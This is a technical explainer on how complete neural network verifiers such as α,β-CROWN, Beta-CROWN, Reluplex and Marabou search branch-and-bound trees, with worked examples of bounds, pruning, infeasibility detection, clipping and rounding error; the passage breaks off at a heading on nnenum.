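# Node selection, pruning and early termination in neural network verification search

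## How a verifier searches a tree of subproblems

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region. For an image classifier, a typical task is to prove that the network still assigns a photograph the same label when each pixel changes by up to a small amount ε. The region contains far too many images to test one by one. A verifier is a program that returns either a proof that the required property of the network's output holds throughout the region, or a counterexample, which is an input in the region for which the output violates the property. A complete verifier always returns one of the two, given enough time and memory.

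Most complete verifiers use branch and bound, a method from mathematical optimisation that dates from 1960. The verifier first tries to prove the property for the whole region at once. If that fails, it splits the problem into subproblems and tries to prove each one, splitting again where necessary. This produces a tree with the original problem at its root. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists α,β-CROWN in first place, a verifier that combines branch and bound with fast bound computations on graphics processors. The competition gave ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, and none if the verifier ran out of time with its tree unfinished, even if its method was sound.

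Trees get large because of the ReLU, the most common nonlinear unit in these networks. A ReLU takes a number z and outputs max(z, 0). It is on when it passes a positive z through unchanged, and off when it outputs 0. If the on/off state of every ReLU were fixed, the network would become a linear function, which standard linear programming software can minimise exactly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verification is NP-complete even for simple properties. Its test networks, prototypes for an aircraft collision avoidance system called ACAS Xu, had 300 ReLUs each. That makes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, so a usable verifier has to rule out nearly all of them in large groups rather than one at a time.

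### One number and its sign

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, put every verification question into a single form. Take a property that is one linear inequality, c·f(x) > b, where f(x) is the network's output at input x. One extra linear layer at the end of the network can compute

m(x) = c·f(x) − b.

This number is the margin. It is positive at inputs that satisfy the property and negative at inputs that violate it. Zero also counts as a violation because the inequality is strict. If the property requires several inequalities to hold, the margin is the smallest of their margins, and if any one of them is enough, it is the largest. Ordinary network layers can compute both the minimum and the maximum. For the photograph, the margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label.

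The verifier must then determine whether the minimum of m(x) over the input region is positive. If it is, the property is true, and if the minimum is negative, the input at which it occurs is a counterexample. Ehlers (2017) had already used a similar device in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, an additional output neuron that is non-negative exactly when a compound condition holds.

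Many tools treat verification as a search for a counterexample, so "satisfiable" in their output means that the property is false. Shmuel and Katz (2026) also reverse the sign in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, where a positive output is the unsafe case.

### Bounds from below and from above

Finding the exact minimum of the margin is as hard as the original problem, so a verifier instead computes a lower bound, a number that the margin provably never falls below within a subproblem. It gets this bound from a relaxation, an easier problem that allows everything the network can do and possibly more. The relaxation's minimum therefore can't be higher than the true minimum, so a positive lower bound proves the property for that subproblem.

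Interval arithmetic is the relaxation that takes the least computation. The verifier starts with the range of each input and computes the possible range of each neuron, layer by layer. Interval arithmetic treats the neurons as independent, which is its weakness. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), which introduced the verifier ReluVal, gives an example in which a steering angle must not exceed 20. The output is the difference of two neurons, 2x + 3y and x + y, with x between 4 and 6 and y between 1 and 5. Interval arithmetic gives an output range of 0 to 22, which is inconclusive. The output could reach 22 only if the first neuron were at its largest while the second was at its smallest, and no input does that. ReluVal avoids the error by carrying the formulas forward instead of only the ranges. The output then simplifies to x + 2y, which lies between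 6 and 16.

A tighter relaxation from Ehlers handles the ReLU itself. Suppose the verifier knows that a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Such a ReLU is unstable: as far as the current bounds show, it may be on for some inputs and off for others. Ehlers allows its output r to be anything that satisfies

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, and r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These three inequalities enclose a triangle, with the graph of the ReLU along two of its sides. The whole problem is now linear, so linear programming can minimise the margin over the relaxed network. A stable ReLU needs no triangle, because its state, on or off, is already known.

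When the lower bound is negative, the relaxation also supplies a point at which the property appears to fail. The verifier runs the corresponding input through the real network. If the margin is negative there too, the input is a counterexample. Otherwise, the point is a spurious counterexample caused by slack in the relaxation. The margin at any real input is also an upper bound on the minimum margin. Bunel and colleagues take their upper bounds from randomly sampled inputs or from the input that the linear program returns, and ReluVal by default tries the midpoint of the region.

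### Two ways to split

If the lower bound is below zero and no counterexample has been found, the subproblem is undecided. The verifier then splits it into two subproblems that together cover it, because each may have a tighter relaxation.

In a ReLU split, one half adds the condition z ≤ 0 and sets the ReLU's output to 0, while the other adds z ≥ 0 and sets the output to z. Neither half needs the triangle relaxation for that neuron. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) built the verifier Neurify on this kind of split in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, after ReluVal, an earlier tool from the same line of work, had scaled poorly to larger networks.

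ReluVal had instead split inputs, cutting the range of one input in half. The smaller input ranges tighten the bounds on every neuron in the network at once. Input splitting is also guaranteed to converge. If L is a Lipschitz constant (a cap on how fast the computed output range can widen as the input range widens) and w is the width of the region, then cutting each side into N pieces reduces the interval error to at most 2Lw/N. But with d inputs there are Nᵈ pieces, which is manageable for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and infeasible for the 784 pixels of a small handwritten digit. Current verifiers choose what to split according to the problem. PyRAT, third in the 2025 competition, splits inputs on smaller networks and ReLUs on larger ones, and CORA, in fourth place, splits both.

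### The loop

At any moment the verifier holds a list of open subproblems, those it has created but neither closed nor split. This list is the frontier, and it begins with the original question as its only entry. Branch and bound then repeats four steps:

1. Pick an open subproblem from the frontier.
2. Split it.
3. Compute a lower bound for each part from a relaxation, and an upper bound from one or more real inputs.
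4. Prune: close every part that the bounds show to be irrelevant, without splitting it further. The remaining parts join the frontier.

In ordinary optimisation, where the aim is to find the minimum itself, the threshold for discarding a subproblem as irrelevant changes during the search. This threshold is the global upper bound, the lowest value the algorithm has found so far at any actual input. The algorithm prunes any subproblem whose lower bound exceeds it, and stops when the global upper bound and the lowest remaining lower bound are nearly equal.

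Verification only requires the sign of the minimum margin, so Bunel and colleagues fix the global upper bound at 0 throughout the search. A subproblem whose lower bound is above 0 cannot contain a counterexample, so the verifier closes it, even if that bound is far from the subproblem's true minimum. If the verifier finds an input with a negative margin, the property is false and the search can stop. If the frontier empties first, the closed subproblems cover the whole region and the property is true.

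### A worked example

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show the loop at work. It is a slight variation on the toy network with which Bunel and colleagues illustrate their framework (theirs lacks the −1). The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −2 and 2, and

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),
b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ − 1),
y = −a − b.

The property is y > −5, so the margin is y + 5 = 5 − a − b. The verifier in this example uses plain interval bounds and splits on ReLUs. When it fixes one ReLU on or off, it does not compute what that implies for the other.

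At the root, x₁ + x₂ ranges from −4 to 4, so a lies between 0 and 4. The input to b ranges from −5 to 3, so b lies between 0 and 3. The lowest margin these ranges allow is 5 − 4 − 3 = −2. A negative bound doesn't prove the property, so the verifier splits on a.

| Subproblem | Range used for a | Range used for b | Lower bound on the margin | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 | −2 | split on a |
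| a off | 0 | 0 to 3 | +2 | closed |
| a on | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 | −2 | split on b |
| a on, b off | 0 to 4 | 0 | +1 | closed |
| a on, b on | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 | −2 | still open |

The second row shows how the fixed threshold saves work. The subproblem with a off has a lower bound of +2, which is above the threshold, so the verifier closes it immediately. Suppose instead that an optimiser looking for the exact minimum had evaluated only the input (0, 0), where the margin is 5. It would have to keep this subproblem, because a lower bound of +2 doesn't rule out a margin below 5.

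In the last row, both ReLUs are fixed, so there is nothing left to split on, but the bound is still −2. The property is nevertheless true, because the lowest margin anywhere in the region is +1, at x₁ = x₂ = 2. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop* that naive neuron splits may also fail to tighten the bounds of modern verifiers when the bounding method handles each neuron separately and cannot propagate the split conditions.

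The size of a tree depends heavily on how the verifier computes bounds and how it splits, apart from the order in which it visits the nodes. In this example, Ehlers's triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of +1 at the root, so the verifier would finish without splitting. Splitting the inputs also avoids the problem, even with interval bounds. Halving the range of x₁ raises the lower bound to 0 on both sides, which is not quite enough to prove a strict inequality. Halving the range of x₂ as well produces four boxes with lower bounds of +1, +2, +2 and +2, so all four close.

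### Which subproblem, and which split

Node selection is the rule for picking the next open subproblem, and the branching rule then determines how to split it, for example on which ReLU. In the worked example, the branching rule determined that a was split before b. Node selection involved no choice there because the frontier never held more than one subproblem.

When papers discuss "prioritising", they often mean branching, the choice of which ReLU or input to split. Neurify ranks the unstable ReLUs by the gradient of the network's output with respect to each one's input and splits the most influential. ReluVal ranks inputs in a similar way, but multiplies each gradient by the width of the input's range. Bunel and colleagues score each unstable ReLU by a rough estimate of how much splitting it would raise the lower bound, and compute all the scores in a single backward pass through the network.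 None of these rules determines which subproblem the verifier visits next. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, explicitly separate the two choices. They take their ReLU heuristic from earlier work and change only the order in which the verifier visits subproblems.

Verifiers commonly choose the next subproblem in one of three orders. Breadth-first search takes the oldest open subproblem, so it works through the tree level by level. Depth-first search takes the newest and follows one branch down until it closes, then backs up to the most recent alternative. Best-first search scores every open subproblem and takes the one with the best score. Suppose the open subproblems are P, Q and R, created in that order, with lower bounds of −0.5, −3 and −1. Breadth-first search picks P and depth-first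 search picks R. A best-first search that scores by lower bound, smallest first, picks Q. "Best" here means furthest from being proved, so the rule is also called worst bound first.

The order in which a verifier explores subproblems can matter because bounding each one is slow. In Bunel and colleagues' experiments, each linear program took more than two seconds on a convolutional image network with 4,804 activation units. The one-hour limit therefore allowed fewer than 1,800 of them, enough for only a tiny fraction of the tree that such a network could generate.

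### Early tools and their order

The designers of the early verifiers paid little attention to node selection. When Bunel and colleagues recast the existing tools as special cases of branch and bound, they found bounding methods of varying quality and several kinds of branching rule, but no deliberate search order. ReluVal and Neurify simply enumerate their subproblems. Reluplex leaves the order to the core of its SMT solver, a general-purpose engine that combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. As far as Bunel and colleagues could tell, that core gives no subproblem priority over another. Ehlers's tool, Planet, iterates over the subproblems it has not yet pruned.

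A verifier that does not deliberately choose an order still visits subproblems in some order. Planet uses a SAT solver that fixes one ReLU after another and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction, so its search is depth-first. ReluVal distributes subproblems across parallel threads and moves work from busy threads to idle ones, so the order depends partly on scheduling.

Bunel and colleagues left the rule for picking the next subproblem open in their general branch and bound framework, and in their own experiments they always took the subproblem with the smallest lower bound. Later descriptions of this "classic" algorithm can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues, for example, present it as first come, first served, with a queue that makes it breadth-first. That version is legitimate, and Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) note in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch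 and Bound* that a first-in, first-out queue, interval arithmetic and input bisection together make a complete verifier. Recent verifiers also pick subproblems in batches to keep a graphics processor busy.

Those experiments showed large gains over the early tools. On 188 ACAS Xu properties, the best variant, which splits inputs, solved 98.40% within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.26% within two hours. Some of the gap may come from software, since Reluplex used a potentially slower linear programming solver. Bunel and colleagues attribute the rest to tighter bounds and better branching. Since all their branch-and-bound variants picked subproblems by the same rule, comparing them does not show how much the order contributed.

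## When a subproblem can be closed

Under any search order, a verifier may close a subproblem without splitting it only if the lower bound on the margin is positive or no input satisfies all the split constraints together. Verifiers differ in how often they can establish one of these conditions and how much computation they need to do so, and this largely determines the size of the tree the search must cover.

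### A positive lower bound

A subproblem can be closed when its lower bound is positive, because this rules out a counterexample however loose the relaxation is. A looser relaxation gives a smaller bound and so closes fewer subproblems. Several of the papers below state the property as m(x) ≥ 0, so for them a bound of exactly zero is also enough.

A parent's lower bound on the margin also holds for each child, because the parent contains every input in the child. The verifier can therefore set the child's lower bound to the larger of the parent's bound and the bound it computes directly for the child.

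One would expect the child's own bound to be the larger, but a recomputed bound can be worse. Take a single input x between −1 and 2 and the margin

m(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.9x + 0.05,

whose true minimum is 0.05, at x = 0. Linear bound propagation, the fast method in most current verifiers, replaces the unstable ReLU here with a line αx that lies below it. Any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid. A common quick rule takes α = 1 if the range extends further above zero than below it, and α = 0 otherwise. At the root this gives α = 1, so m(x) ≥ 0.1x + 0.05, with a minimum of −0.05. The verifier then halves the range at 0.5. In the right half the ReLU is always on and the bound is +0.1, so that half closes. In the left half, from −1 to 0.5, the rule switches to α = 0 and the bound becomes −0.9x + 0.05, with a minimum of −0.4. The child's bound is lower than its parent's, and the verifier should keep −0.05.

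A better slope makes the split unnecessary, since α = 0.9 gives a bound of +0.05 at the root. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) searches for good slopes by gradient steps. The search can stop at any point because every slope it tries gives a valid bound. The slopes also affect the computed ranges of neurons deeper in the network, so the final bound can be tighter than one from a linear program built on fixed ranges.

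A test that closes fewer subproblems can still reduce total verification time if it runs fast enough. On the easiest tasks in Xu and colleagues' experiments, which used an image network with 3,172 ReLUs, their verifier needed 2,589 branches on average, while the linear-programming verifier of Bunel and colleagues needed 585. But Xu and colleagues' verifier took 11.9 seconds on average, compared with 522.5 for the other. It processed each branch nearly 200 times faster, partly because a graphics processor handled subproblems in batches of 400.

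### Subproblems that contain no inputs

The worked example left one subproblem open, "a on, b on", with a lower bound of −2. For a to be on, x₁ + x₂ must be at least 0, and for b to be on, −x₁ − x₂ − 1 must be at least 0, which means x₁ + x₂ must be at most −1. No input meets both conditions, so the subproblem is infeasible. The verifier may close it because an empty set cannot contain a counterexample. By convention the minimum over an empty set is +∞, so infeasibility is the extreme case of a positive lower bound.

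Plain interval bounds never reveal this, because they treat a and b as unrelated numbers, and the bound stays at −2 for ever.

Carrying formulas forward closes the subproblem because the resulting margin happens to be positive. With both ReLUs on, a = x₁ + x₂ and b = −x₁ − x₂ − 1, so y = −a − b = 1 and the margin is 6. No actual input has that margin, because a and b are never negative and the margin 5 − a − b cannot exceed 5. The subproblem is therefore empty, but this method closes it without detecting that.

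Xu and colleagues construct a case in which the lower bound is still negative after every ReLU has been split. Two ReLUs receive the same input x, between −1 and 1, and the network outputs their difference, which is always 0. The property is that the output is never negative. Splitting both ReLUs produces four subproblems. The two in which both ReLUs are on or both are off close, because the output formula is x − x or 0 − 0. If one is on and the other off, the formula is x or −x, and bound propagation minimises it over the whole range from −1 to 1 and returns −1. No input satisfies the constraints of either of these subproblems, since x cannot be negative and non-negative at once, but both stay open with no ReLU left to split.

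Most combinations of ReLU states are empty, meaning that no input produces them. In a network with two inputs, each ReLU in the first layer switches state along a straight line, and n lines cut the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. With 300 ReLUs in that layer, at most 45,151 of the about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations contain an input, leaving aside inputs exactly on a line.

Input splitting never creates an empty subproblem, because cutting a box across one of its sides gives two smaller boxes, and every point in them is a valid input. A ReLU split instead constrains a value that the network computes from the inputs, and earlier splits may already have made that constraint impossible to satisfy. Bunel and colleagues list the absence of such conflicts as one advantage of input splitting.

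### How a verifier detects infeasibility

The most direct test is a linear program. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, each split constraint is a linear inequality in the inputs, so a linear programming solver can determine whether any point satisfies all of them. In the worked example, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1 together imply 0 ≤ −1, so the solver would find that no point satisfies both.

If some ReLUs are still unstable, the linear program contains their triangle relaxations. If this relaxed problem has no solution, no input satisfies the subproblem's constraints. But the relaxation may have solutions that correspond to no real input, and then the verifier has to keep splitting.

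A single feasibility test can cover both grounds for pruning. Bunel and colleagues point out that a verifier can add the constraint "the margin is at most 0" to the relaxation and check only whether a solution exists. If none exists, the subproblem is either empty or contains only safe inputs, and the verifier can close it without determining which.

A verifier can also detect a conflict by tightening the ranges of individual neurons. With a on, x₁ + x₂ is at least 0, so the input to b is at most −1. With b on, that input must be at least 0. No number satisfies both limits. After a split, Bunel and colleagues tighten ranges by solving two linear programs per neuron, one for each end of the range. The tighter ranges also shrink the triangles of the remaining unstable ReLUs. This takes a lot of computation, and on some problems they found it sufficient to update only some of the layers.

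Dual methods avoid linear programming solvers by moving the constraints into the function they minimise. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) attaches a multiplier β ≥ 0 to each split. It adds βz to the margin for a ReLU that is off (z ≤ 0) and −βz for one that is on (z ≥ 0). Each added term is zero or negative at every input that satisfies the splits, so the sum is no larger than the margin there. Minimising the sum over the whole input region therefore gives a valid lower bound for the subproblem, whatever the values of the multipliers.

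The verifier computes this bound in one backward pass, carrying linear coefficients from the output to the input and adding the multiplier terms at each layer that contains a split ReLU. If each input may vary by up to ε around a centre x₀, the result is

g(β) = −ε‖a + Pβ‖₁ + (Pᵀx₀ + q)ᵀβ + aᵀx₀ + c.

Here β is the list of all multipliers, ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, a and c describe the linear lower bound without the split constraints, and P and q describe the constraints. Setting every multiplier to zero recovers CROWN, the bound propagation method that this one builds on. Gradient ascent then increases g(β).

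On an infeasible subproblem, g can grow without limit. If both splits in "a on, b on" have the same multiplier β, the two added terms are −βs and −β(−s − 1), where s = x₁ + x₂. Their sum is β for every s. Even if the verifier starts from the interval bound of −2, the bound becomes −2 + β, which passes zero at β = 2 and has no maximum. This happens with every contradictory set of linear constraints, because some weighted sum of them reduces to an impossible statement such as 1 ≤ 0, and scaling up the weights raises the bound.

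A program cannot wait for a subproblem's lower bound to reach infinity, so *Beta-CROWN* detects infeasibility when that bound exceeds the upper bound the verifier already has from a real input. In practice, the verifier drops the subproblem sooner, because the usual pruning rule applies as soon as the lower bound is above zero.

### What completeness requires

Xu and colleagues use their example with the two identical ReLUs to prove that branch and bound is incomplete when it uses only their bound propagation. They then prove that it becomes complete if linear programming is used to detect every infeasible leaf, where a leaf is a subproblem with no unstable ReLUs left.

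That condition is slightly too weak. The proof assumes that bound propagation finds the exact minimum on every leaf that contains inputs, but bound propagation minimises over the whole input region, including inputs that violate the splits. For example, splitting the ReLU in the earlier one-ReLU margin gives the leaves x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, where the margin is 0.1x + 0.05 and −0.9x + 0.05 respectively. Minimising these formulas over the full range from −1 to 2 gives −0.05 and −1.75, so neither leaf closes, though both contain inputs and have a true minimum of 0.05. A linear program that includes the split constraint finds this minimum on each leaf.

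Xu and colleagues' verifier does not have this gap, because its linear programs recompute the bound as well as check feasibility. It runs them only when further splitting no longer improves the bounds or when no unstable ReLUs remain. In the experiments, it ran them once more than 12,000 subproblems were open. If a linear program closes a subproblem, the verifier tries to close its parent next, and if that succeeds, it discards everything below the parent.

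*Beta-CROWN* is complete without solving linear programs. Once the verifier has split every unstable ReLU, no relaxation remains, g(β) is concave, and its maximum equals the exact minimum of the margin on the leaf. Gradient ascent with a line search, which chooses each step's length by trial, converges to that value. If the leaf is empty, the lower bound eventually exceeds the upper bound.

In ordinary runs the verifier takes only 20 gradient steps per subproblem, so it can fail to detect that a subproblem is infeasible. The subproblem then stays open with a valid but low bound, which slows the search but doesn't make the answer wrong. According to *Beta-CROWN*, most runs finish or time out before the verifier has split every unstable ReLU, so the completeness guarantee has little direct effect on results.

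The split constraints help much more by improving bounds higher in the tree. On an image network with 3,756 ReLUs, *Beta-CROWN* needed 205 branches per property on average. Xu and colleagues' verifier, which ignores the constraints during bound propagation, needed 2,455 with the same basic branching heuristic. The running times, 6 seconds and 106 seconds, are harder to compare because they come from different graphics processors. On a smaller network, *Beta-CROWN* explored more branches on average than Xu and colleagues' verifier, about 510,000 against 120,000, but timed out on 6% of properties instead of 17%. Branch counts are a poor measure there because a faster verifier explores more branches before an unsuccessful run reaches its time limit.

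### Cutting away part of a subproblem

The tests described so far either close a whole subproblem or leave all of it open. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) instead removes only the parts that are already safe or that violate the splits. The method is part of α,β-CROWN.

Bound propagation produces a linear function that lies below the margin throughout the subproblem. A standard verifier keeps only the minimum of this function and splits the subproblem if that minimum is negative. A verifier that keeps the whole function can limit further work to the inputs where it is zero or negative, because the property is already proved wherever it is positive.

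In the one-ReLU example, the root bound was 0.1x + 0.05, which is positive for every x above −0.5. Clipping removes those values and leaves the range from −1 to −0.5, a sixth of the original. The ReLU is always off in this range, so the margin is −0.9x + 0.05, which is at least 0.5. The verifier therefore proves the property without splitting.

A ReLU split also gives a linear constraint on the inputs, even when the split condition itself concerns a neuron deep in the network. If the split requires z ≥ 0, and bound propagation has found a linear function of the inputs that lies above z, then that function must also be at least 0. Inputs where it is negative cannot belong to the subproblem.

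Zhou and colleagues apply these constraints in two ways. The first, relaxed clipping, shrinks the box of inputs. Given a constraint a·x + c ≤ 0, it takes each input xᵢ in turn and sets the others to the values in the box that make the constraint easiest to satisfy, which gives their terms the smallest possible total, Mᵢ. Then xᵢ can be at most (−c − Mᵢ)/aᵢ when aᵢ is positive, and at least that number when aᵢ is negative. This gives the smallest box that contains every input satisfying the constraint. The verifier then re-evaluates its stored linear bounds for the hidden neurons over the smaller box. In one example, with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while a full round of bound propagation could take 10 seconds.

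Complete clipping tightens the range of each neuron directly, without changing the box. It minimises or maximises the neuron's linear bound subject to the constraint, again with a multiplier β. For one constraint, the dual function is concave and piecewise linear, with breakpoints at known values of β, so the algorithm sorts these values and finds where the slope stops being positive. This gives the exact answer in O(n log n) time for n inputs. With several constraints, the algorithm adjusts one multiplier at a time, which gives a valid range but not always the tightest. A round took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi limited to ten iterations, at similar accuracy.

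The worked example shows how the two differ. In the subproblem "a on, b on", both inputs start between −2 and 2. Applying x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1 separately to this box lowers both upper limits to 1 and reveals no conflict. If the verifier applies them in turn, each time to the latest box, the lower limits exceed the upper limits in the third round. Complete clipping finds the conflict in one step, because the largest input to b subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 is −1, so b cannot be on.

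Zhou and colleagues' toy example has two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 1. The hidden neurons receive z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7, and the property is that the output, ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), is never negative. The ordinary lower bound is −19/6. On the half with z₁ ≤ 0, relaxed clipping shrinks the box to x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 5/7, which proves that the second ReLU is off and raises the bound to −2. Complete clipping also recovers z₁ ≤ 0, so both ReLUs are off, the output is 0 and the half closes. (A verifier that sets the first ReLU's output to 0 after the split needs only relaxed clipping here.) The other half cannot close because it contains a counterexample at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, where the output is 1 − 2 = −1.

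When the verifier splits inputs, Zhou and colleagues split first and then clip each half with its parent's constraint. Each half is a smaller box, so the "easiest" values of the other inputs are less extreme and clipping removes more than it would before the split. The table covers three competition benchmarks that use input splitting: neural controllers (lsnc), aircraft collision avoidance (acasxu) and components of computer systems (nn4sys). It gives the total number of subproblems and, in brackets, the total time for the properties that each method verified.

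| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping before the split | Relaxed clipping after the split | With complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million (115 s) | 92.4 million (99 s) | 66.4 million (98 s) | 5.3 million (84 s) |
| acasxu | 7.15 million (281 s) | 3.12 million (151 s) | 2.56 million (150 s) | 1.53 million (169 s) |
| nn4sys | 4.44 million (1,581 s) | 2.69 million (1,194 s) | 2.30 million (1,166 s) | 2.14 million (2,846 s) |

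Complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96.3% on lsnc and by 78.6% and 51.8% on the other two benchmarks, but time fell by much less. On lsnc, each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long, so the total time fell by only 27%. On nn4sys, complete clipping was slower than no clipping. It verified one more property on acasxu and no more on the other two.

The gain is clearer on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues tried to prove within three days that a controller for a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor was stable. Without clipping, the verifier ran out of time. With relaxed clipping it finished in 58 hours after 2.63 billion subproblems, and with complete clipping it finished in 22 hours after 1.11 billion. On a version with a larger region, the verifier finished only with complete clipping, which took 29 hours.

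Clipping also helps when the verifier splits ReLUs, though less. To limit computation, the verifier applies complete clipping only to the neurons that a branching heuristic ranks as most important. Adding clipping to β-CROWN raised the number of verified properties from 119 to 126 on the cifar100 image benchmark and from 135 to 140 on tinyimagenet. On a small vision transformer, which also contains nonlinear units other than ReLUs, clipping removed nearly 45% of the subproblems and roughly halved the average time.

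### Rounding errors and solver tolerances

The proofs that pruning is sound assume exact arithmetic, but verifiers compute with rounded numbers. If rounding makes a lower bound slightly too high, the verifier may close a subproblem that contains a counterexample and never revisit it. A bound that is slightly too low only causes some unnecessary splitting. A reported counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a report that the property is true depends on every closure in the tree, of which there were millions on lsnc.

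Single precision, the usual format on graphics processors, keeps about seven significant digits, so neighbouring numbers near 100 are about 0.000008 apart. If the margin is the difference between two scores of that size, the rounding error in a single operation can exceed a very small margin, and a network adds up thousands of terms.

Tests for crossed limits have the same weakness. Suppose one constraint implies z ≥ 0.1 + 0.2 and another implies z ≤ 0.3. Only z = 0.3 satisfies both. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, which is greater than the stored value of 0.3. The lower limit appears to exceed the upper one, so the verifier closes a subproblem that may contain an input.

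Linear programming solvers also introduce error because they stop when a solution is optimal to within a tolerance, often one millionth per variable. The reported minimum can therefore be higher than the true one. With 5,000 variables that each range over an interval of length 1, these errors could total 0.005. A verifier that treats the reported minimum as a proven bound could then close a subproblem whose true minimum is −0.001.

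Dual bounds are less exposed to this error. Every non-negative choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, whether or not the optimiser has converged, so the only remaining risk is rounding in the evaluation of g(β). A verifier that uses a linear programming solver can also use this fact by taking the solver's multipliers, replacing any negative ones with zero, and recomputing the bound itself.

A verifier can control the remaining rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, or by repeating the final evaluation in exact fractions. Both slow down a step that runs millions of times. A faster safeguard is to close a subproblem only when its bound exceeds a small positive threshold, but this protects the result only if the threshold is larger than the accumulated error. With a threshold, the verifier also cannot prove properties that hold by less than that amount.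 Xu and colleagues' example with two identical ReLUs is such a case, because its true minimum is exactly zero.

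## The case for depth-first search

Depth-first search always picks the newest subproblem that pruning has left open, so it follows one branch to its end before it backtracks.

Depth-first search keeps the frontier short because it stores at most one unexplored sibling at each level of the current branch. Each child differs from its parent by a single split, so the solver can reuse most of the parent's state. SMT solvers, which keep their decisions on a stack, already work this way. Depth-first search also soon reaches subproblems in which every ReLU is stable, which makes the relaxation exact.

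### How far down the exact subproblems lie

A branch can become exact long before the verifier has split on every ReLU. In their Reluplex experiments, Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds fixed all the others. In an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, that is about 30 splits, which a depth-first search can reach in about 30 steps. A breadth-first search must first work through all the levels above, which contain more than a billion nodes in a full binary tree, although pruning removes most of them.

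Depth-first search helps most when a verifier can recognise a counterexample only at the bottom of the tree. Bunel and colleagues point out that Planet returns a counterexample only after it has assigned a state to every ReLU. Verifiers that run a real input through the network at every subproblem gain less from going deep, because they may find a counterexample near the root. Reluplex can also finish early. On a small network that Katz and colleagues work through by hand, it finds an input that satisfies the query without splitting.

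Input splitting weakens the argument further. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues, 2019) presents a short recursive verifier and labels it depth-first search. The verifier halves the input box and calls itself on the first half, then on the second. A branch ends when the relaxation rules out the unsafe outputs or when every ReLU is stable throughout the box. The paper contributes a better rule for choosing which input to split, but gives no argument for depth-first order. The number of unstable ReLUs limits the depth of ReLU splitting, but input splitting has no such limit, because if the boundary at which a ReLU switches state runs through a box, it nearly always runs through at least one of the halves.

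### The decision stack in Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex keeps a current value for every variable in the network and lets these values temporarily violate the constraints. If a ReLU's output doesn't match its input, Reluplex repairs it by changing one of the two. It splits on a ReLU only after it has repaired that ReLU five times. To split, it assumes one of the ReLU's two states, pushes that assumption onto a stack and continues. If a variable's lower bound later exceeds its upper bound, Reluplex undoes the latest split and tries the other state. If there is no split left to undo, the property is true.

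Reluplex can sometimes undo several splits at once, a technique called back-jumping that comes from SAT solvers. Katz and colleagues give the example of a search that is eight splits deep when it discovers a contradiction that split 5 had already caused. Reluplex can then drop splits 8, 7 and 6 immediately, without trying the other state of any of them.

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the current design of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou keeps the stack but changes what happens at each node. Its default procedure, DeepSoI, adds up how far the current values violate the ReLU constraints and uses partly random steps to reduce that total. A total of zero means it has found a counterexample. If DeepSoI does not reach zero, Marabou splits on the ReLU that it estimates has the largest effect on the total.

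The newer design also reduces the computation needed for each split. For a ReLU with input z and output r, Marabou adds a variable s = r − z before the search begins, and requires both s and r to be at least 0. It can then turn the ReLU on by adding the limit s ≤ 0, or off by adding r ≤ 0, without a new equation. The linear programming solver's table of equations therefore stays valid, and Marabou no longer has to copy it before a split and restore it afterwards. *Marabou 2.0* reports that this cut the solver's running time by more than half.

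Variable bounds and ReLU states change during the search. Marabou keeps them in data structures tied to a "context level", which rises by one at each split. Backtracking lowers the level and automatically restores the structures' earlier values.

A search that jumps around the tree loses much of this benefit. Two subproblems 30 splits deep may share only the root, so moving from one to the other means undoing 30 splits and applying 30 different ones. Depth-first search usually undoes one or two. The saving matters less for verifiers on graphics processors, since they store the bounds of each subproblem separately and process hundreds together. Following a single branch also gives them too few subproblems to fill a batch.

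Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of 745 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. These savings come from a well-built stack and many other improvements, and they don't show which search order is better, because both versions backtrack in the same way. *Marabou 2.0* justifies the design by speed, memory and simpler code, none of which depends on where counterexamples are likely to be.

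### Path enumeration in nnenum

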